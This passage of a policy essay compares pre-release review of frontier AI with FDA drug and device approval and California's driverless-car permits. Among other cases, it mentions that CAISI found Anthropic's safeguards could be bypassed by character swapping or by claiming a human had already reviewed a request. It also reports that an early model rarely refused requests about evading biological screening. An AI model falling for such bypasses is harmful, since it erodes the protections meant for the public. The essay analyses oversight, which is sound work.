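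UK AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards, so deciding whether to release it would also require testing those safeguards.

There was little time for such a decision. Constantin dates the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10-13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. UK AISI finished testing four days before the release and published its account two weeks after it. On the day of the release, OpenAI gave the model its own highest cyber rating, "Critical", and restricted the more permissive version to approved security users. But UK AISI had no power to hold the model back, and the four days between testing and release were little time to find a mistake in a router, rerun the test and argue about the result. The testing period also lasted four days,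 and a single median run of GPT-6 Astra would have taken almost half of it.

Biological testing of the same model started earlier. SecureBio, a private group, got access on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It had tested several versions of the model with different safeguards. With the separate filters that screen conversations switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards planned for release had refused throughout, so the fix added a second layer of protection. Still, the test led OpenAI to change the model before release, even though SecureBio had no legal power to require it.

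SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later. If OpenAI had changed the model again after that, the testers would have had sound findings about the wrong version, as the FAA engineers did.

### How small CAISI is

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of UK AISI. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could look for dangerous abilities. Working with Anthropic, it found that users could get round the company's protections by swapping characters or claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed both weaknesses.

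The count is a poor measure of depth, since an assessment could be a few days of standard questions or something like Zero Energy. CAISI's budget makes many assessments like Zero Energy unlikely. IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts its funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million. This consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, so a third of the money is temporary. IFP assumes each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing.

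IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year for a minimal version of the tasks in the government's AI Action Plan, and $84 million for all of them. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a larger centre with its own secure computing facilities. The table compares these figures with the budgets of older regulators.

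| Body or plan | Approximate money per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | $15 million |
| CAISI, White House request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| CAISI with all its tasks funded, by IFP's estimate | $84 million |
| Expanded centre proposed by the Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| UK AISI | $80 million |
| FAA, aviation safety only | $1.7 billion |
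| FDA, human drugs only | More than $2 billion |

The last two rows make CAISI look even weaker than it is. The FAA's safety staff oversee airlines, pilots and mechanics as well as new designs, and the FDA monitors thousands of drugs already on sale, whereas there are only a few frontier developers. But the table also omits the work that drug companies do for the FDA. They run and pay for the trials, and the agency mainly checks the results, while CAISI has to develop many of its own tests. The comparison with Britain is fairer, because UK AISI does similar work. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

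CAISI also lacks independence, which more money would not fix. Its appointed director, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up shares in Anthropic to take the post. SecureWorld reports that Burns lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to the Anthropic connection while the administration was in a dispute with the company. The objection has some merit, since a regulator should worry about loyalty to a former employer. But nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of training frontier models got it at a handful of companies, so a strict rule against such ties would exclude much of the expertise CAISI needs.

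The next director resigned after a few months. By November 2026 the government had renamed the centre, now CAISSI, and it still had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its assessments, and two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also let politicians soften a finding about a company they favour or make one harsher about a company they dislike, and outsiders cannot detect either without published assessments.

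In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Fees and private verifiers

Regulators can pay for better review by charging applicants. Fees supply almost half of the FDA's budget, and a company paid about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025 to submit a new drug application with clinical data. The money has added review capacity, and standard reviews took roughly half as long a decade after the fees began. But the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry each time Congress renews the programme, which gives companies a say in the terms. The fees also came with the deadlines that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied.

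For frontier AI, the money would be easy to raise. Five companies had agreements with CAISI in May 2026. If they split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay about $17 million a year, a trivial amount next to what they spend on computing. ABC News notes that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. The danger is that so few companies would be paying. The FDA can risk offending one drug company among hundreds, but a centre funded by equal voluntary payments from five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one stopped paying. A compulsory levy, set by law and owed whatever the reviewer decides, would avoid most of this problem, though the companies could still lobby Congress together over the rate or the deadlines.

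The other remedy is to let private firms do the testing, since they can pay market salaries and hire faster than a government. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, adds that private testers might be better protected from political interference, but warns that those paid by the laboratories they audit could end up approving systems without real scrutiny. Several US bills would create licensed private verifiers.

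An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this risk is serious and that better rules can reduce it. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that auditors under this system tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were often well above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

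Regulators could copy most of this for AI. A public body could choose the verifier for each model and pay it from a levy, so that developers could not shop around as medical device makers did. Repeating measurements would be harder than it is for chimney emissions, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. Two competent teams may get different answers because one built better tools around the model. Whoever repeats the tests also needs the same access to the model, which developers currently grant voluntarily, and Anthropic withheld one model from UK AISI. Private verifiers would therefore reduce the number of tests a government has to run, but it would still need staff who could run them. Sexton accepts this, and wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year even if private firms do most of the work.

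## Whether approval prevents harm: the evidence from drugs and medical devices

A regulator with good staff and good tests can still do more harm than good if it keeps too many useful products off the market. Medicine is the best field for checking this. A drug is a fixed chemical, so all studies of it examine the same thing. Companies compare it with a placebo or an older treatment in controlled trials, and hospitals record deaths and injuries. Congress also changed the rules on known dates, such as when it set review deadlines in 1992, so researchers can compare the years before and after. Even so, they have argued for fifty years about whether the most important change did any good.

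### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, began reviewing an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. The drug was already available in more than 20 countries, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

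Kelsey found that the thalidomide application consisted largely of anecdotes and testimonials, and that nobody had checked whether the rats in the safety tests had absorbed the drug. She declared the application incomplete, which prevented it from being approved automatically at the review deadline. The manufacturer, William S. Merrell, constantly pressed her to approve it, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew the application.

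Thalidomide caused deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports 17 such births in the United States. The drug never went on sale there, but Merrell had given it to about 1,200 American doctors for experimental use without the FDA's knowledge.

In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an opinion piece against the FDA's present powers, Hooper and Henderson (2024) argue that the agency does not deserve credit for keeping thalidomide off the US market. They are right that Kelsey did not know about the birth defects and that the decisive evidence came from countries where the drug was on sale. If every country had waited, the harm would have come to light later, among patients in whichever country sold the drug first. But Kelsey's objections were sound on the evidence she had, and the law gave her a reason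 to wait by requiring the company to prove the drug was safe.

Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and exaggerated advertising since 1959, without much success. After thalidomide, Congress passed his bill unanimously. Companies had previously had to notify the FDA before selling a new drug, but the 1962 law made sales illegal until the agency approved it. The law also required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and it let the FDA stop or change trials on people.

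Hooper and Henderson object that proof of efficacy would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, and that the FDA could already refuse unsafe drugs. That is a fair criticism of the efficacy rule, but they overlook the new controls on trials, which directly addressed how Merrell had distributed the drug to American doctors.

### Peltzman's estimate

Kefauver wanted his law to stop patients from wasting money on drugs that did not work. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that it had cost far more than it saved them.

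Peltzman counted drugs based on a chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he fitted a model to data from 1948–1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 a year for the years after 1962, so he attributed the entire drop to the law.

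Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. He estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay, from the way new drugs' market shares varied with their prices. Each year's new drugs produced a surplus of about $52 million annually before the law and $10 million after it. Since people use a drug for many years, he converted the annual loss of $42 million into a lump sum of $420 million for each year the law was in force. Americans spent about $5.2 billion a year on prescriptions at the time.

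Peltzman weighed the 1962 law's costs against the money it saved on useless drugs. If advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen once doctors had some experience with them. But these drugs' average market share was 8.3% both one year and four years after launch. Peltzman therefore put the waste in the first year at only $0.4 million. He concluded that the law's net effect was like a 5–10% tax on prescriptions, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data.

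Presidents' economic advisers cited this result in 1975, 1987 and 1989, according to Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*. But several steps in the argument are open to doubt:

- **The baseline.** The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to a low of 27 just before the law passed. Measured from that low, the later average is a drop of about 40%, compared with 61% from the average for 1951–1962. The larger effect depends on the model's prediction that numbers would have recovered, and the model rests on 15 years of data. Comparison with Britain supports a large effect, since the American count fell by 54% relative to the British one. But later economists found that drug research had become less productive in Britain too, though by less, so the law probably caused only part of the decline.
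- **Doctors' ability to learn.** Steady sales show that a drug works only if doctors can tell whether it does. Many patients recover anyway, which is why researchers use control groups. The 1962 law also required the FDA to re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938 for safety alone. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many were combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman left out of his main calculation, so this does not refute his figure for new chemicals. It does show that useless medicines could stay on the market for years.
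- **His own expert data.** Peltzman also used evaluations by the American Medical Association. They cast doubt on 16 of 80 new drugs from 1960–1962, either because the drug might not work or because a cheaper one worked as well. For 1964–1970 the figure was nine of 94. The share of doubtful drugs thus fell from 20% to just under 10%, which an arbitrary quota would not explain. Peltzman replied that the statistical evidence for a change was weak and that the money at stake was small.
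- **What he left out.** The 1973 article does not cover drug safety, and Peltzman conceded that its method suits neither very harmful nor very beneficial drugs. He wrote that a separate analysis of those made the law look worse. The article also puts no value on scientific knowledge. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits the FDA with making companies find out how drugs work, which helps people who never take the drug in question.

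Mulligan, who is sympathetic to Peltzman, thinks the hardest problem was establishing how many of the missing drugs would have proved ineffective. He avoids it by studying generic drugs, which copy medicines doctors already know. The FDA approved about 54 generics a month in the two years to April 2017 and 73 a month in the next two. Retail drug prices rose 3.7% relative to other prices in the first period and fell 1.5% in the second. Other things also affected prices, but the figures suggest that slow approval is costly when little is left to learn about the product. They don't show how the 1962 law affected new drugs, about which reviewers had much more to learn.

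Peltzman was probably right that the law kept useful drugs from patients. His claim that the law was no more selective than a quota on new drugs is much weaker.

### Promising drugs that failed in large trials

Companies usually test a drug on people in three phases. In phase 1, they check for obvious toxicity, typically in 20–80 healthy volunteers. In phase 2, they try several doses on a few hundred patients, and often measure something in the blood instead of whether patients live longer or feel better. In phase 3, they typically follow 300–3,000 patients for longer and generally measure the outcomes that matter to the patients.

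The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes 22 drugs, vaccines and devices that had promising results in phase 2 but disappointed in phase 3. Fourteen did not work as hoped, one had a safety problem, and seven had both problems. The table gives four examples.

| Product | Why it looked promising | What the larger trial found |
|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, for heart disease | Raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" | Among 15,000 patients, those who took it were 25% more likely to have a major cardiac event and 58% more likely to die |
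| Semagacestat, for Alzheimer's disease | Lowered a protein in the blood that many researchers blamed for the disease | Patients' thinking got worse, and their risk of skin cancer at least doubled |
| NovoSeven, for bleeding in the brain | Reduced deaths and disability among 399 patients | Less bleeding among nearly 850 patients, but no fewer deaths and more blood clots |
| CoStar, a stent that keeps heart arteries open | Encouraging early studies | Serious cardiac events in 11% of patients, against 6.9% with a rival stent |

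Pfizer reportedly spent more than $800 million on torcetrapib, so it had a strong reason to find out early whether the drug was dangerous. It evidently believed the cholesterol results. NovoSeven is more worrying, because its earlier trial was randomised and did measure deaths and disability.

The FDA chose these cases to make a point, and published them in January 2017, when, as BioPharma Dive noted, several critics of its approval standards were rumoured candidates to run the agency. The FDA warned that the cases do not show how often phase 2 results are misleading. A better guide is *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development*, which found that roughly half of the drugs that enter late-stage development fail, mostly over safety or efficacy concerns. Companies pay for late trials only when they expect a drug to succeed, so the people who know most about these drugs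 misjudge about half of them.

The approval rule probably prevented harm from torcetrapib, even though the FDA never had to refuse the drug. A company that could sell it on its cholesterol figures would have had much less reason to pay for a trial of 15,000 people. These trials might still have happened without a legal requirement, because insurers and doctors would want some evidence and companies fear lawsuits.

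In 14 of the 22 cases, the only problem was that the product did not work. Such products can still hurt people, for instance if a cancer patient takes one in place of a better treatment. Peltzman thought the waste from ineffective products was negligible, but the failure rate in late trials is a good reason to think he underestimated it.

### How strict the standard should be

Regulators could demand less than the usual 2.5% risk of passing a useless drug, but trials of the same size would then reject more drugs that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the standard that does the least total harm to patients. In a simplified form, they minimise

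expected harm = P(useless) × α × A + P(works) × β × R

- α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial.
- β is the chance that a drug that works fails it.
- A is the harm of approving a useless drug, such as its side effects.
- R is the harm of refusing a drug that works.

A stricter standard lowers α and raises β. Isakov and his co-authors used American data on the deaths and disability each disease causes to set the relative size of A and R. For a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it, R is very large, because patients have little to lose from a useless drug and much to gain from a good one.

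An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all drugs work, and a trial is just large enough to detect 80% of those at the usual 2.5% standard. The best standard for a trial of that size is then:

| Relative harm of the two errors | Best α | Good drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| False approval is five times as bad | 2.4% | 20% |
| Both are equally bad | 8% | 8% |
| False refusal is ten times as bad | 28% | 1% |

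On these assumptions, the usual standard makes sense when approving a useless drug does about five times as much harm as refusing a good one. That may be true of a hay fever drug, but hardly of one for pancreatic cancer. By this reasoning, a working version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* found, as mentioned earlier, that the usual standard is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, where a threshold of 27.9% would be best, and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

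The main weakness of this approach is that it treats the supply of drugs as fixed, when a lenient standard would attract worse drugs. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) compares the cost of a trial, C, with the profit from an approved drug, R (not the R in the formula above). If α is higher than C/R, a company can expect to make money by testing drugs it knows to be useless, and nearly all approvals could be mistakes. The paper recommends an α of roughly C/(4R).

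If a trial costs $50 million and approval brings a profit of $1 billion, the recommended α is 1.25%. At an α of 27.9%, a company with a worthless drug could expect $279 million from its $50 million trial. If approval were worth only $150 million, the trial would lose money on average. A lenient standard for deadly diseases is therefore safest where profits are modest or where the company loses them if the drug later proves useless.

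The FDA already varies its evidence standards in some ways. For serious diseases with few treatments, it can approve a drug based on a laboratory measure that is "reasonably likely to predict" a benefit, and then require further trials. This is risky if the measure is a poor guide, as with torcetrapib, which improved cholesterol levels but increased deaths in a large trial. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), a draft FDA guidance would also allow some trials without a fixed false-positive rate if the company and the agency agree on another justification.

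### Medical devices and the problem of recall figures

American device law offers two main routes to market. The riskiest new devices, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves, need full approval, which normally requires clinical trials. Most other devices that need review go through a route called 510(k), after a section of the law. The manufacturer must show, usually without a clinical trial, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device may have entered by the same route, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that nobody tested properly on patients.

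Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined the most serious recalls of 2005–2009 in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011). Of the 113 recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k) and 21 through full approval. Most of the rest had been exempt from review. Critics of 510(k) often cite the 71% figure as proof that the process is unsafe.

But far more devices use that route. The Government Accountability Office counted the applications the FDA decided in fiscal years 2003–2007, and its figures allow a rough comparison.

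| Route | Serious recalls, 2005–2009 | Share of recalls | Devices let onto the market, 2003–2007 | Recalls per 100 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 80 | 71% | About 12,160 | 0.7 |
| Full approval | 21 | 19% | About 170 | 12 |

The ranking is now reversed. The rates are crude because the years do not match and many recalled devices were older. The FDA also approved more than 600 changes to fully approved devices in those years. Counting each change as a new device lowers the rate for full approval to about 2.5 per 100, which is still higher than the rate for 510(k).

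*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2021) found the same pattern by following individual devices that entered the market between 2008 and 2017. Devices with full approval were nearly three times as likely to be recalled as those that came through 510(k), and about seven times as likely to have a recall of the most serious kind.

The recall rate mainly reflects what kind of device takes each route, so it doesn't show that full approval makes devices dangerous. Fully approved devices include pacemakers, which can kill if they fail, while most 510(k) devices could not do comparable harm. Doctors also watch implants more closely. To learn what the review itself achieves, researchers need to compare similar devices that went through different reviews.

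DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, made two versions of its metal ASR artificial hip, with similar cups. In the United States, the version for total hip replacement qualified for the 510(k) pathway, and the FDA cleared it in 2005 without a clinical trial. The other version, which caps the patient's own bone, needed full approval. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the FDA had rejected this version in 2009 because the company's data did not establish that it was safe and effective. DePuy kept selling the total-replacement version in the United States and both versions abroad. In August 2010 it recalled both, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one of the two.

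Full review kept the second version from American patients, but a closely related device was cleared through the easier 510(k) route. This is only one product, and critics of 510(k) naturally choose the worst examples, but it is much better evidence about the two routes than the recall totals are. The FDA has since required full approval for all metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

### Why medical trials are so informative

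Approval works best for drugs partly because drug tests can be repeated, which may not be true of tests in other fields. A second research team can give the same chemical to similar patients and see whether it gets the same result, as later trials of NovoSeven did. Repeating a test is harder when the product changes afterward, as Boeing's software did.

Drug regulators can also measure outcomes. Deaths and strokes are easy to count, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators usually know where to look for trouble, such as in the liver, which breaks down many medicines. A regulator that does not know what kind of harm to expect cannot decide what to count. Even with drugs, some rare side effects appear only after approval.

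Finally, patients are largely independent of one another. If one person in a trial has a heart attack, the next is no more likely to have one, so 15,000 patients provide 15,000 separate pieces of evidence. Infectious diseases are one exception. Chatbot users are less independent than patients, because a user who finds a way around the safeguards can publish the method. The failure rate that testers measured a week earlier may then be far below the actual rate across all users.

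## What happens after approval: updates, new risks and withdrawal

A trial can test a product only in its current form, on the people who take part. After approval, doctors prescribe a drug to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials, and companies update their software, as Boeing did with MCAS. Some side effects are so rare that they appear only after many people have used the product.

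Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news site. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial of 1,000 patients includes even one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 10%

and doctors could easily dismiss a single case as a coincidence. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case beforehand, the company would need to test the drug on about 30,000 people. Few drugs would reach patients if regulators always insisted on that, so they have to learn about some risks afterwards.

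### Safety problems in approved drugs

In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 to measure how often safety problems emerge after approval. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and safety communications (public alerts about a risk) until February 2017. Healio (2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and a quarter of the affected drugs took six years or more.

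The FDA issued 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications, but only three drugs left the market. In most cases the FDA evidently thought that doctors could keep using the drug if they knew about the risk, so these figures do not mean that it wrongly approved a third of the drugs. Downing and his co-authors also found more safety events among drugs approved shortly before a review deadline, which supports earlier work by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn.

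The figures are higher for cancer drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took a later safety action on 69% of them, after a median of 2.2 years. But that count includes ordinary new label warnings, which Downing's did not. Only 11.5% of the drugs received a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons.

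The FDA uses approval to get more evidence. Of the 110 new drugs it approved between 2009 and 2012, 88% came with at least one compulsory follow-up study or similar requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. A company seeking approval has a strong reason to accept such conditions. But the promise of later studies could become an excuse for approving drugs on weak evidence. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes the FDA putting more emphasis on evidence after approval and making more use of fast routes that can rely on fewer and shorter trials.

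### Recalls of AI medical devices

Nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, which usually requires no clinical trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of them with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

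About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This early peak seems to be real, even though many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated the risk of recall at 3.4% in the first year and 8.2% over five years.

Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Their results look similar at first sight, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

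The gap nearly disappeared once they adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, their model predicts a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty around both numbers is far larger than the difference. Whether the device included hardware mattered more. The two studies cover largely the same devices, so they are not independent evidence. Missing validation probably leads to some recalls, but it may partly be a sign of a hurried manufacturer or a complicated product.

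Ren and her co-authors found a stronger link between recalls and problems in use, such as people using a device in ways its maker had not expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of such problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. Testing before launch is unlikely to catch many of these problems, because they depend on what hospitals do with the device later.

### Approving updates in advance

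If every software update needed a new application, manufacturers would either swamp the FDA or stop improving their products. To avoid this, the FDA lets manufacturers of AI devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their likely effects.

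Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another application. The law firm Ballard Spahr notes that the manufacturer must still apply if it departs from the plan or wants a change that the plan does not cover. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes.

For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from more hospitals and release the new version if it misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed test. The manufacturer could do this every few months without a new review. It would need a new review before making the program look for tumours too, or before replacing the test with an easier one.

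A written limit of this kind might have helped with MCAS. But the manufacturer still decides whether an update fits its plan, so this is also self-referral, although an inspector can later compare the update with the plan. The method suits products with one task and a clear test. An update to a general-purpose chatbot could improve every ability in the plan and worsen one that nobody thought to list.

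### California's staged permits

California approves driverless cars in stages, so that each stage produces evidence for the next. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in them and charge fares. The table shows the route for ordinary cars under the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the CPUC's permit.

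| Stage | Agency | What the company needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | That it meets the conditions for a first test permit |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Commercial deployment | DMV | Another 50,000 miles without a driver, and a safety case |
| Paid passenger rides | CPUC | A DMV deployment permit and a plan for passengers' safety |

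A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to help it judge one, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Regulators have to rely mainly on the safety case, because 50,000 miles of driving show very little about injuries. Figures from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, imply that human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles where its cars operate. A car with five times that rate would still have nearly a 40% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

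### Cruise: approved in August, suspended in October

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, applied to the CPUC in December 2022 to expand its paid service in San Francisco. It could already give free driverless rides throughout the city at any hour, but it could charge for them only at night and only in some areas.

San Francisco's transport agencies objected. They wanted Cruise's fleet to grow in limited steps and to stay out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours. People had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and December 2022, most of them by Cruise cars. Cruise's cars had blocked buses and trams, obstructed a fire engine and driven over a fire hose.

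CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) rejected these requests. It treated the city's arguments as objections to existing policy, which the procedure did not allow, and called the city's incident reports "anecdotes". The commission's rules required a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan but set no minimum for the cars' past performance. The resolution left the cars' technical safety to the DMV and did not limit the fleet's size. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners approved the expansion by three to one, as they did for Waymo, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

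The city had also calculated that Cruise's cars injured people more often than human drivers do. The commission answered that four injury crashes in an estimated 790,000 miles were too few to tell, and that other vehicles had struck the Cruise car from behind in three of them. It was right that four were too few, since human drivers would have had about three over that distance at the rate above. But the same data could not show that Cruise was safe. One of the commissioners, John Reynolds, admitted in a CPUC (2023) press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. The CPUC held this lack of data against the city, whereas the FDA would have held it against the applicant.

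A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, as InsideEVs reported. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman at a crossing and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), Cruise showed officials a video the next day that ended at the first stop, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account, telling the press that it had shared the material proactively. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe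 and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Under the CPUC's rules, this automatically suspended the paid service too. Cruise soon stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A refusal in August would probably not have prevented the crash, because Cruise could already run driverless cars in that part of the city without charging passengers. It might have kept the fleet smaller.

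### Waymo: a good record and a freeway ban

Waymo won its wider permit on the same day and under the same rules as Cruise, so the CPUC's review did not distinguish between two companies whose later records differed. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles and, by Waymo's own calculation, had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer in all. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) relays these figures, which imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

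A good average record can hide a serious weakness in unusual situations. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo had also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June to fix the problem, but the fix evidently didn't work.

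On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has corrected the fault. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The DMV let the cars keep driving on city streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from. Its new rules of April 2026 expressly allow such partial measures, including limits on location, speed, weather and fleet size. A regulator that can only suspend a whole permit may hesitate to act on a fault that affects a small part of the service.

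### What approval adds to later control

Governments can recall a product that they never approved. In the US, for example, manufacturers certify their own cars rather than seeking government approval before sale, but a federal agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. California's permits add speed and shift the burden of proof to the company. The DMV could stop Cruise immediately, and Cruise then had to show that it had fixed the problem.

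The first section's formula includes H, the net harm from a dangerous deployment. If harm builds up steadily, then roughly

H = h × (D + W)

where h is the harm per day, D is the number of days until the regulator finds out, and W is the number of days it then takes to stop the product. Reporting duties shorten D, and a credible power to withdraw shortens W. In Cruise's case, the DMV had the full video 11 days after the crash and suspended the permits 11 days later. D would have been longer if the DMV had relied on Cruise alone, so a reporting duty needs a second source of information and a penalty for hiding things. With Waymo, the DMV acted within a week of the construction closure incident.

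When D and W are short, a regulator can approve a product on weaker evidence. When they are long, the outcome depends almost entirely on the first decision. The CPUC's decision about Cruise would have been a poor one to rely on in this way. Fast withdrawal helps little if the worst harm happens all at once, or if nobody can take the product back. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as the recall and return of Claude Fable 5 showed in 2026, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

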